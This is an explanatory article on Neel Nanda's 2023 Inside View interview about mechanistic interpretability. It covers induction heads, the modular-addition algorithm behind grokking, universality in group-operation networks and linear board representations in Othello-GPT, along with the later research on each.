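# Neel Nanda on The Inside View (2023): reverse engineering neural networks

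## The interview and the idea of reverse engineering a network

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from a very large set of numbers, called weights, rather than from instructions a programmer wrote. An automatic training procedure adjusts the weights over many examples until the network does its task well. Developers choose this procedure but not the method the trained network uses to get its answers, and they usually cannot say what that method is. Mechanistic interpretability studies a trained network's internals to recover the algorithms it has learned. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, contrasts it with behavioural work, which studies only a network's inputs and outputs.

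In 2023 Michaël Trazzi, host of the podcast The Inside View, interviewed Neel Nanda, who worked on reverse engineering neural networks at Google DeepMind. The episode, *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability, superposition and grokking* (2023), came out on 21 September and runs for 124 minutes. Trazzi also published a transcript, The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, which has errors such as "Entropic" for Anthropic, the AI company where Nanda used to work. The interview is separate from the Future of Life Institute's *Neel Nanda on What is Going on Inside Neural Networks* (2023), a podcast episode released that February, and from the four-hour Machine Learning Street Talk episode that Trazzi quotes to Nanda.

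Nanda earned a mathematics degree at Cambridge, spent a year doing three AI safety internships, and then joined Anthropic to work under Chris Olah, whom he credits with founding mechanistic interpretability. After leaving Anthropic, he worked independently and led a study of how a small network does modular addition, which convinced him to stay in the field.

### Why expect to find anything

On the podcast AXRP, shortly before he joined DeepMind, Nanda compared reverse engineering a network to recovering the source code of a compiled program, the unreadable form that a machine runs. The comparison assumes that a network has something like source code. Many people in machine learning doubt this, and in the Trazzi interview Nanda calls it a "bold hypothesis".

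Nanda's argument starts from what a network can do, which is multiply lists of numbers by matrices, add the results and apply a few simple nonlinear functions. Some algorithms are easier to build from these operations than others, so training should tend to find the easier ones. He also claims that these are "algorithms that make sense to humans". The claim about training is fairly safe, but this one is an empirical bet. Nanda treats it as one, because his definition of the field includes finding out whether such structure exists at all.

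In 2023, Nanda thought the bet would hold for a long while. He told Trazzi that researchers' lack of skill limited progress much more than any inherent obscurity in the networks, and that he did not expect unfamiliar concepts to be a large problem up to roughly human-level systems. He did expect trouble from a model that had worked out the equivalent of 22nd-century quantum mechanics. Barez and colleagues leave more room for such trouble to come early. They count any reusable unit of information in a network as a concept, whether or not people have a word for it, and they describe the concepts people have no word for as underexplored.

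### The parts of a transformer

Modern language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token from the ones before it. Its weights stay fixed once training ends, but its activations, the numbers it computes while making a prediction, change with every input.

At each token's position the model keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream. It begins as a representation of the token itself. Every layer reads from it and adds something to it:

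new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a block of artificial neurons that works on each position separately. Nothing overwrites the stream, so its final state is a sum of contributions, and researchers can examine what each component added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel between layers, with hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. Nanda draws the stream as the trunk of the diagram because it carries larger vectors than the layers do and because many circuits skip several layers. Engineers usually draw the layers as the trunk and the stream as a thin bypass.

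Attention is the only part that moves information between positions. It consists of many heads working in parallel. From the stream at each position, a head computes a query, a key and a value, which are short lists of numbers, often 64 or 128 long. To update position *i*, the head compares the query at *i* with the key at each position *j* up to and including *i*:

score(*i*, *j*) = (query at *i* · key at *j*) / √*d*

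The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and summing the results, and *d* is their length. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head then averages the values using those weights, multiplies the result by one more matrix and adds it to the stream at *i*. Saying that a head "attends to" a position just means that the weight there is large. Elhage and colleagues stress that one can analyse where the information comes from, which the queries and keys determine, separately from what information is moved, which the values determine.

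Nanda thinks of networks as feature extractors, with the stream holding the features they extract. Given "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris", a model might detect that the text is in English, that it mentions a European landmark and that a city should come next. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks store such features as directions in the space of their activations. An activation vector *h* is then roughly a sum α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, where each φ is the fixed direction for one feature and each α is how strongly that feature is present. Nanda finds the idea plausible because a neuron can do little with its input except take a weighted sum, which amounts to measuring it along a direction. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which this is the best description of every concept, from a weak version, in which it fits only some.

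A model may not use a direction or suggestive attention pattern that researchers find in it, so they test this with ablation. They remove or replace part of the computation, for instance by setting one attention head's output to zero, and measure how much worse the predictions get.

### Induction heads: from "Neel" to "Nanda"

In the interview, Nanda uses his own name as a worked example. "Nanda" is generally unlikely to follow "Neel", but if "Neel Nanda" has already appeared in a text, it becomes a very good guess the next time "Neel" comes up. An example is the fragment "Neel Nanda wrote to Neel", where we assume for simplicity that each word is one token.

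A model with a single layer of attention cannot look up the token it needs. At position 5, the query comes from the second "Neel". The useful token is "Nanda" at position 2, but its key comes from "Nanda" alone and holds no record that "Neel" came before it. The head could match the first "Neel" instead, but it would retrieve only "Neel". Training might set the weights so that "Neel" always matches "Nanda", but that memorised pair would not help with a name absent from the training data. Elhage and colleagues found pairs of this type in their one-layer models. When one kind of head reaches the fragment "R", it attends back to "Ralph" and predicts "alph".

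(Nanda tells Trazzi that a head cannot tell which keys are neighbours. That is a little too strong. Transformers do have information about position, and even one-layer models have heads that attend to the previous token. The missing ingredient is the neighbour's *content* inside the key.)

Two layers solve the problem. A head in the first attends, at every position, to the position just before, and copies what it finds there into the stream:

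| Position | Token | Added by the first-layer head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neel | nothing useful |
| 2 | Nanda | "the previous token was Neel" |
| 3 | wrote | "the previous token was Nanda" |
| 4 | to | "the previous token was wrote" |
| 5 | Neel | "the previous token was to" |

A head in the second layer, called the induction head, computes its keys from this enriched stream. Its query at position 5 comes from "Neel", and its weights match that query to keys that record "Neel" as the previous token. Position 2 has such a key, so the head attends there and its value carries "Nanda" to position 5, which raises the model's score for "Nanda" as the next token. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because the first head's output feeds the second head's keys.

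The procedure doesn't depend on names, or on any word being likely to follow another, so it should also work on gibberish. Elhage and colleagues tested this by repeating a sequence of random tokens three times, and the heads still attended to the right places. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), again with Nanda among the main authors, used this test to define an induction head as one that, on repeated random text, attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence (prefix matching) and raises the probability of that token (copying).

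Olsson and colleagues published a comment alongside their paper in which Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measured how complete this account is. He replaced the heads' real attention patterns in two-layer models with idealised ones, and measured how much of the damage from ablating each head this avoided. For the previous-token head it was 99%. For the induction head, exact matching of the kind in the table gave about 65%, and allowing matches on two preceding tokens added another 10%, which left about a quarter of that head's contribution unexplained. Olsson and colleagues also saw signs in GPT-2 of a second mechanism that would look the same from outside. In this mechanism, the model retrieves the earlier token's position number and shifts it forward by one.

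### From two layers to 70 billion parameters

Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in a two-layer model with attention and no MLPs, which is much simpler than a commercial system. Olsson and colleagues then examined 34 transformers, the largest with 13 billion parameters (roughly the number of weights), and found induction heads in every one with more than one layer. Nanda calls this one of the best vindications so far of studying tiny models. When Trazzi asks about a figure of 70 billion, Nanda says he looked for the heads himself in Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model that the company had not released, and found them. This interview remark has no published data behind it. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), a paper on Chinchilla's internals from the same summer, instead studies how the model picks the letter of the right answer in a multiple-choice question.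 The usual tools worked at that size, but the explanation they gave proved only partial when the researchers randomised the answer labels.

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning, a stronger claim than that the heads exist in large models. They used "in-context learning" to mean that a model predicts tokens late in a text better than early ones. Their evidence was uneven, and they graded it themselves. In models of every size with at least two layers, the heads appeared in the same short stretch of training in which in-context learning jumped. When they altered the architecture so that a single layer could form induction heads, one-layer models showed the jump too. In small attention-only models, ablating the heads removed almost all of the in-context learning. They ran no ablations on their large models, where the evidence was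 mainly correlational.

Later work has narrowed the claim. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. Across 19 language tasks, the function-vector heads drove performance. This seems to conflict with the 2022 hypothesis largely because "in-context learning" has two meanings. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), ablating function-vector heads did more harm to learning a task from a few examples, while ablating induction heads did more harm to the measure Olsson and colleagues had used, which is how much better a model predicts late tokens than early ones. The 2022 hypothesis therefore looks reasonable for that measure but wrong for learning from examples, which is what most people mean by the term.

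In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proposed a theory of how induction heads form. They proved that the weights of a simplified transformer stay within a 19-dimensional subspace during training. In their experiments, only three of those dimensions accounted for the appearance of an induction head, and the time the head took to form grew with the square of the text's length.

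### Confirm, attack, explore

When asked how he works, Nanda describes three modes. In the first, he has a guess about what a model is doing, works out what should be true if the guess is right, and checks whether it is. In the second, which begins when the checks go suspiciously well, he looks for an experiment that would disprove the guess. Trazzi takes this to mean that Nanda thinks he is wrong, but Nanda says he thinks he is right and tests the guess this way because he feels insecure about it. In the third, he has no idea where to begin, so he plots things and follows whatever seems odd. He credits this mode with his biggest insights.

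The induction-head work includes examples of the first two. The two-layer mechanism implies that certain products of weight matrices should map tokens onto themselves. Elhage and colleagues checked a statistic for that property and found it extreme in every induction head, but wrote that the check might be circular because of how they had picked the heads. The attack was the random-token test, which they thought was probably the hardest test available.

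Nanda says that people underrate how far hypotheses can drive this research. Trazzi objects that Nanda said several times on Machine Learning Street Talk that one must be willing to be surprised, which sounds like the opposite advice. Nanda answers that both are true. A hypothesis gets a researcher started, and someone with no expectations has trouble noticing that a result is surprising. He recommends having several hypotheses, ideally from a five-minute brainstorm, and assuming that they are probably all wrong. He gives the example of his work on modular addition, where he found trigonometry he had not expected.

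He is stricter about baselines. He says a common mistake is to produce a number and call it big without checking what the same measurement gives after a random rotation, a shuffle or a guess. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) shows why such a comparison is useful. Ablating every induction head reduced two models, of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, to chance on a task of predicting artificial sequences, and badly damaged the performance of a third model, of 3 billion. Ablating an equal number of randomly chosen other heads did little or no harm, so the damage cannot be explained just by the number of heads removed.

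Nanda's sharpest complaint is that people who come to AI safety through abstract arguments tend to build elegant theories from toy models and write detailed research proposals that never include checking a real language model. He helped find induction heads in a toy model, so he doesn't object to toy models themselves. But Olsson and colleagues later looked for the same heads in models thousands of times larger, and he wants research plans to include that kind of check from the start.

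## Modular addition and grokking

Nanda tells Trazzi that he is more confident in the algorithm a small transformer uses for modular addition than in any other algorithm found inside a network so far. Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed third number. On a clock, for example, five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock.

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used 113 as the fixed number. Their network, a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons, received two numbers, *a* and *b*, each from 0 to 112, and had to give the remainder when *a* + *b* is divided by 113. The researchers trained it over and over on the same 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and kept the rest for testing. They also applied weight decay, a training penalty that favours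 small weights.

The network soon got every training pair right while still failing on the unseen ones, so it had memorised its examples. Nothing seemed to change for thousands more passes through the training data, but after about 10,000 passes its accuracy on the unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100%. Alethea Power and colleagues had reported this kind of late jump in 2022 and named it grokking. Nanda repeats a story, which he cannot vouch for, that they found it by leaving a failed run going over a weekend. He thought the mystery was well suited to reverse engineering because the network was tiny and the task was clean and mathematical.

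### Adding numbers by adding angles

The network turns numbers into angles. It gives the number *a* the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number called the frequency. With *k* = 1 the numbers 0 to 112 go once round a circle, and with *k* = 14 they go round it 14 times. Adding the angles of two numbers gives the angle of their sum. Because a full turn leads back to the start, the sum and its remainder after division by 113 fall on the same point of the circle.

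Nanda and colleagues found these steps:

1. The embedding, a table with one row for each number, supplies cos(*wa*), sin(*wa*), cos(*wb*) and sin(*wb*).
2. The attention and MLP layers combine them using two identities from school trigonometry: cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*), and sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*).
3. For every possible answer *c*, the output weights compute cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)) = cos(*w*(*a*+*b*))cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a*+*b*))sin(*wc*). This reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct.
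4. The network does this for several frequencies at once and adds up the results. The answer with the highest total wins.

For example, 60 + 70 = 130, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 113. At *k* = 14, the number 60 has an angle of 156.1° and 70 has an angle of 242.1°. The angles add up to 398.2°, and subtracting a full turn leaves 38.2°, which is the angle of 17.

One frequency would be enough in principle, but the right answer would win by only a tiny margin. With only *k* = 1, the right answer, 17, scores 1 and its neighbour 18 scores 0.998. The network that the researchers studied most closely used five frequencies, *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If they all count equally, 17 scores 5 and 18 scores about −1.97, because at most of these frequencies a step of one number is a large jump round the circle. The highest-scoring wrong answers are 1 and 33, at about 2.6 each.

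Nanda is impatient with people who conclude that the network learned trigonometry. He says "it memorized 113 numbers". The network never has to compute the sine of an arbitrary angle, because it has only 113 possible inputs and can store a value for each. Strictly, it stores 113 values for each sine and cosine it uses. He is impressed that training arrived at the sine curve as something useful to store.

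### How good is the evidence?

Tom Lieberum, a co-author, found the first clue when he noticed that the network's internals were strangely periodic. The embedding table had sizeable components at only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and the later parts of the network made substantial use of five. A simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance for 433 of the 512 neurons.

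Those are correlations, so Nanda and colleagues also intervened on the network. When they replaced the activations of the 433 neurons with the values the formula predicts, the loss (the measure of error that training minimises) rose by only 3% and accuracy did not change. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the outputs clearly harmed performance, while removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%. The loss was already about 0.0000002, so the improvement is too small to matter in practice, but it means that whatever else the network had stored did not help. Finally, they deleted the ten directions through which the neurons should affect the answer, a sine and a cosine for each key frequency. The loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that results from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

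This is about as complete as such evidence gets, but the 79 remaining neurons fit the single-frequency formula less well, and five cosines account for only 95% of the variance in the outputs.

### Three phases behind one jump

Once the researchers knew the final algorithm, they used two measures to look for it in earlier snapshots of the network. For *excluded loss*, they deleted the key frequencies from the outputs and measured the network's loss on its training pairs. This barely affects a network that only memorises, because memorised answers spread across all the frequencies, but a network that relies on the algorithm fails. For *restricted loss*, they deleted nearly everything except the key frequencies to see how well the algorithm works on its own.

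| Phase | Passes | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Loss on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | rises | starts to fall | stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | suddenly falls |

The middle phase is surprising because the ordinary curves show a network that is perfect on its training pairs, useless on the others and apparently stuck. When Trazzi asks for evidence that the circuit forms gradually, Nanda points to excluded loss, which ends this phase worse than random while the training loss remains excellent. The network is changing how it answers the training pairs without getting them wrong. Performance on unseen pairs does not improve yet because the memorised part still adds rubbish to the output. It rises sharply when cleanup removes that part. Nanda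 therefore calls the sudden generalisation "an illusion", because the circuit that generalises formed gradually and only the cleanup was sudden.

Both measures can be computed only in hindsight, because they require knowing which frequencies the finished network uses. Nanda and colleagues say they could not have predicted when the jump would come.

The paper shows that these networks do not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, that weaker weight decay delays the jump, and that with enough training data the gap between seen and unseen pairs disappears. In The Inside View's transcript, Nanda offers his explanation for this as "just my guess". He thinks memorisation is easier for training to reach, but the algorithm does the same job more simply, so weight decay keeps pulling the network towards it. He thinks the network can get from one to the other because there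 is a route along which training performance never drops. (The transcript has "test performance" at one point, which must be a slip.) The squared weights do shrink during circuit formation, as his guess implies, but that doesn't rule out other explanations.

### Does the algorithm come even earlier?

Work from 2026 supports the claim that the jump hides slow progress, but it gives less support to the idea that a network memorises first and builds the algorithm afterwards.

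*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues at Yale, 2026) studies networks with one layer of hidden neurons and no attention, mostly with modulus 23 instead of 113. Each neuron's random starting weights can be written as a mixture of waves at all 11 available frequencies, but by the end of training each neuron has a single frequency. A wave grows faster the stronger it already is and the better its position in the neuron's input weights lines up with its position in the output weights. Growth therefore speeds up further growth, and the wave with the best start soon becomes much larger than the others. The paper proves this for a simplified network with small initial weights and calls it a lottery ticket mechanism because the random starting weights determine which wave wins.

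A single neuron of this kind adds badly because its output mixes the useful term cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)) with noise that depends on where its wave begins. When many neurons share a frequency and their waves begin at evenly spread positions, most of the noise cancels. Even in the ideal case, though, false peaks remain at 2*a* and 2*b*, half as high as the true one. For 3 + 9, the network's output is highest at 12, with smaller peaks at 6 and 18.

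Nanda and colleagues wrote that the final frequencies are unused during memorisation. But in the Yale networks all the frequencies grow from the start, and by the time a network has memorised its examples, it already contains a distorted version of the final solution. Weight decay then prunes the losing waves. The total size of their weights keeps growing through the first stage of generalisation, whereas in Nanda's transformer it was shrinking at that stage.

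Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, tested this more directly. He trained networks without attention on addition modulo 97 and examined them when they first got 99% of the training pairs right, at which point they got 0% of the unseen pairs right. He then replaced each neuron's weights with clean waves, keeping only the dominant frequency and the positions of the original waves. The rebuilt networks got about 85% of the unseen pairs right. In a harsher test, he trained networks on data in which 30% of the labels were wrong. These networks never generalised and ended with 0.4% of the unseen pairs right, but got 95.8% right after he rebuilt them.

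The trained networks must have supplied the right frequencies and positions, because Swaroop got only about 1 in 97 right when he ran the same procedure on random weights. But the clean waves may have supplied part of the answer too. When he kept the learned strengths of the waves instead of making them all equal, the early networks reached only 37% to 63% accuracy. The method also failed completely on networks with tanh neurons. So the ingredients of the algorithm are present at memorisation, but in a form the network cannot yet use. None of these networks had attention, and nobody has shown that Nanda's transformer also contained these ingredients in its first 1,400 passes.

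The Yale proof assumes that waves are the right thing to look for. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) derived them from the training data. In modular addition, changing *a* by one shifts every answer by one, and waves are the patterns that keep their shape under such shifts. Early in training, each wave therefore grows or shrinks almost independently of the others. If no wave in a neuron grows fast enough to overcome weight decay, the neuron fades away.

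In their experiments, they gave one training example in ten a random label. With no weight decay, the network memorised everything and scored zero on unseen pairs. With a little, it generalised but still remembered the wrong labels. With five times as much, it generalised and forgot them. When they doubled the weight decay from there, the network failed to learn at all. The results fit Nanda's guess that weight decay drives the change, and show that it can do so only within a certain range.

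### Do different networks learn the same thing?

Universality is the hypothesis that every network trained on a given task ends up with the same algorithm. If it were true, researchers could take one network apart and know how the others work. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) tests the hypothesis by moving from modular addition to a wider family of tasks, in which a network combines operations from a mathematical group. A group is a set of operations in which carrying out one after another always has the same effect as a single operation in the set. The paper's main example is the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. The network is given two rearrangements and must output the single one that has the same effect as doing both in turn.

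Mathematicians can represent each element of a group by a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the two elements. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network looks up the matrices for *a* and *b*, multiplies them, and scores each candidate *c* by multiplying the product by the matrix for the inverse of *c* and summing the diagonal. That sum is largest when *c* is right, because the matrices then cancel to the identity matrix. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the sum is 2cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)), so Nanda's earlier algorithm is a special case.

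Most groups have several such representations, and the researchers trained 50 networks on the five-object task to see which they would use. The networks differed only in the random seed, which sets their starting weights. Most often, a network used a one-dimensional representation, which records whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps, together with a four-dimensional one. Other networks learned different representations, or more of them. Simplicity did not predict the choice well. The networks learned one four-dimensional representation more often than another that performs better for the same total size of weights, which is hard to explain if weight decay simply selects the most efficient solution.

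Chughtai and colleagues concluded that strong universality, the idea that all networks learn the same features and circuits, is false here. They still accepted a weak form, in which networks draw somewhat arbitrarily from a shared set of them. Nanda suggests to Trazzi that one might reverse engineer several copies of a network and compile something like a periodic table of the algorithms it could learn.

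He also says several times that the paper may have the algorithm wrong. He had heard of "a fairly compelling rebuttal" but had not yet read it. He doesn't name it, but the description fits *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2024), in which Stander, Yu and colleagues thank him for telling them not to hold back for fear of offending him.

Stander and colleagues trained the same kind of network on the same task and found neurons that test simple facts about the combined rearrangement. They found no matrix multiplication, except in the trivial one-dimensional case. Suppose a neuron tests whether the combined rearrangement moves object 5 to place 1. The first rearrangement moves object 5 to some intermediate place, and the second brings an object to place 1 from some intermediate place. The combined rearrangement moves object 5 to place 1 exactly when those two intermediate places are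 the same. The neuron assigns each of the five places a number, say 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, and subtracts the number for one intermediate place from the number for the other. If the places match, the difference is zero and the neuron does not activate. Twenty-five such facts are enough to identify any rearrangement. The set of all rearrangements that move object 5 to place 1 is a coset, which gives the account its name.

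More than 99% of the neurons in Stander and colleagues' networks showed at least some of this pattern. In 126 of 128 networks trained on five objects, removing the neurons that didn't show it left accuracy unchanged. They also argued that counting shared cosets would produce the same correlations that Chughtai and colleagues had taken as evidence for matrices. In another test, they changed how the neurons respond to negative sums. A neuron of this type normally outputs nothing when its sum is negative, so it misses many mismatches. When Stander and colleagues made the neurons respond to negative sums as well, the loss fell, which they said the matrix account does not predict. This test now looks less decisive, because He and colleagues later saw the loss fall after the same change in modular addition with 23, a prime number, where there are no useful cosets.

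In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues argued that both teams had missed part of the structure. In the four-dimensional case, the network learns five evenly spaced points, the corners of the four-dimensional tetrahedron that Nanda describes to Trazzi. Each rearrangement's matrix moves these corners onto one another. A neuron that measures where one corner ends up along a fixed direction can therefore take only five values, one for each coset. This account agrees with Chughtai and colleagues that representations matter and with Stander and colleagues that individual neurons respond to cosets.

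Wu and colleagues also tried to settle the matter with a stricter test than ablations. They wrote a program that uses an explanation of a network to prove a minimum for its accuracy. Trying all 14,400 inputs would give the exact accuracy without any understanding of the network, so a good explanation should allow a faster proof. Using their explanation, the program ran three times faster than trying every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. The two earlier explanations yielded no useful guarantee. For the other 55% of networks, their explanation is either incomplete or too loose to prove much, and Wu and colleagues call it only a step towards unification.

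Zhong and colleagues reported in 2023 that some networks trained on modular addition average the two points on the circle, whereas Nanda's added the two angles. The averaging method became known as the pizza and Nanda's as the clock. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argued that both methods carry out the same, more abstract algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number below 91 from its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. Because 113 is prime, a network cannot split the problem as cleanly. Instead, each neuron responds to a run of numbers that are neighbours on its own circle. At *k* = 14, for example, 1, 9, 17, 25 and 33 sit side by side, which partly explains why 1 and 33 came closest to 17 in the example above. Neurons at other frequencies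 respond to other runs, and only the right answer lies in all of them.

McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies needed for a comfortable margin grows only logarithmically with the modulus. The counts in their trained networks followed that curve for clocks, pizzas and networks without attention, but the simplest design, with one hidden layer and no learned embedding, uses every frequency.

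This preserves universality by describing the networks more coarsely, but the omitted details can matter. If *a* and *b* lie on opposite sides of a circle, their average falls near the centre, where its angle is hard to read. A pizza network has to use its other frequencies to get such pairs right, while a clock network doesn't have this problem.

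## How networks store information: the Othello model and superposition

Nanda's modular addition network stored numbers as points on circles, which he had not expected. He tells Trazzi about a similar surprise in a transformer that plays the board game Othello. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves does not directly show who holds which square.

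Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. They trained it to predict the next move from only the names of the squares already played, such as C5 or F4, without giving it the rules or any picture of the board. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorised games cannot explain this, because when the researchers retrained the model without any game that opens with C5, about a quarter of all possible games, the error rate on ordinary games was still only 0.02%.

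### Black and white, or mine and yours

To find out whether the model tracks the board, Li and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that used the model's activations to predict whether a given square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which use only a weighted sum of the activations, got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer. Nonlinear probes, which have their own layer of neurons, got as few as 1.7% wrong.

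The board looked like a counterexample to the idea that networks store features as directions, because if they do, a weighted sum should be enough to read anything the model has computed. Alternatively, the nonlinear probe might have been computing part of the board itself. Li and colleagues had some evidence against that, because the same kind of probe got about 25% of squares wrong on an untrained network.

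Nanda's answer was that the probes had the wrong labels. The model predicts moves for both players under the same rules, so whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player about to move, not on their colours. If *m* is +1 for a disc that is "mine" and −1 for one that is "yours", and *t* is +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is, then the disc's colour is *m* × *t*, with +1 for black and −1 for white. No weighted sum of *m* and *t* gives that product. The direction that represents "black" reverses with every turn, so a linear probe cannot recover the colour, but a nonlinear probe can compute it from the owner and the turn.

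Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, tested both labellings on Li's model:

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained their own Othello models and got almost the same figures for the linear probes, 75.8% and 99.5%.

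The new labels also made it easy to edit the board. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the current player's, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg added a multiple of that square's "mine" direction to the residual stream at every layer. They then took as many of the model's top predictions as there were legal moves on the edited board and counted the mismatches. Without an edit, the model averaged 2.72 errors per position because its predictions still fitted the old board. Adding the "mine" direction cut this to 0.10. Li's earlier method, which adjusted the activations step by step until a nonlinear probe changed its answer, left 0.12. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc left 0.02.

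### What a probe can miss

Nanda calls probing "slightly conceptually cursed". Suppose someone wants to know whether a very weak language model distinguishes nouns from verbs, and uses GPT-3 as the probe. GPT-3 can find the nouns by itself, so its success would reveal nothing about the weak model. He therefore wants probes too simple to do any computing. Even then, a probe may find information that the model never uses.

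A simple probe can also score fairly well using information that is easy to read from the input. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calculated how much of the Othello board can be guessed from who placed each disc, ignoring later colour changes. For black and white, this shortcut gives 80%, which is more than the linear probe's 74%. That probe's score is therefore no evidence that the model tracks the colour changes. For "mine" and "yours", the shortcut gives 81% and the probe gets 99%, so in that case the model must be doing more than the shortcut does.

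Hazineh and colleagues found a clear case of a model storing information it did not use. Linear probes could read much of the board from a single-layer model, but editing its internal representation of the board did not steer its moves. In their eight-layer model, editing the last two layers also had no effect, although the probes were almost perfect there.

Editing the "mine" direction changes the model's moves, so later parts of the network must use that information. This doesn't show that the model relies only on its representation of the board. From about the 30th move onwards, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. A shortcut could work well late in a game, when most of the few empty squares may be legal. But editing the board representation still worked at that stage, with 0.11 errors per position. The researchers suggest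 that the model has several circuits for the same task.

### A board or a bag of rules?

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. With the full set of random games, every model's error rate was below 0.1%, but it rose to between 2.8% and 6.2% when a model had to produce two moves in a row. Yuan and Søgaard looked for a linear map aligning one model's activations with another's, rather than probing for squares. They report up to 99% accuracy, even without matched examples to learn the map from, and call this considerably stronger evidence for an internal board than the earlier work. The method avoids the problem of choosing labels, but two models could also match because they had learned the same shortcuts.

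In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) give more direct evidence of a shared board representation. They trained transformers on several Othello variants at once and found that probes trained on one variant could edit the model's internal board for another nearly as well as that variant's own probes.

Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, working in Nanda's own training programme, raised the main objection in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024). They looked for the algorithm that computes the board and found many separate rules, each about a small part of it. Under one rule, roughly, if someone has played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the network shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". The rule is wrong when B4 or C4 is "mine", and later layers correct the mistake. Other neurons respond to patterns that make one particular move legal. Neurons in three of the later layers detected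 about three quarters of the 1,036 such patterns almost without error. Lin and colleagues could not rule out a single neat algorithm alongside the rules, but their best guess was that there is none. Singh and colleagues extended this work in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) with a tool that describes each neuron by a logical rule about the board.

Readers of the 2024 report replied that a transformer may not be able to do much better. The obvious method updates the board after every move, which takes up to 60 steps in sequence, but the model has only eight layers. When a layer computes the board for move 20, only later layers can use that board at move 21. Any fast parallel method may look like a collection of local checks. This seems right, and it means the two findings are compatible. Lin and colleagues describe how the model computes the board, while Nanda's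 probes and edits concern how it stores the result. Rules that are only usually right would also explain some of the remaining errors. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the total probability the model gives to illegal moves grows during a game and reaches 7.1% by move 58.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model tracks a coherent board, using only its predictions. One test was whether the model predicts the same next moves after two different openings that lead to the same board. A version of Othello-GPT that Li had trained on championship games mostly failed. It also broke down as soon as the researchers replaced some of its moves with other legal ones. The version Nanda studied, which was trained on random games, passed both tests.

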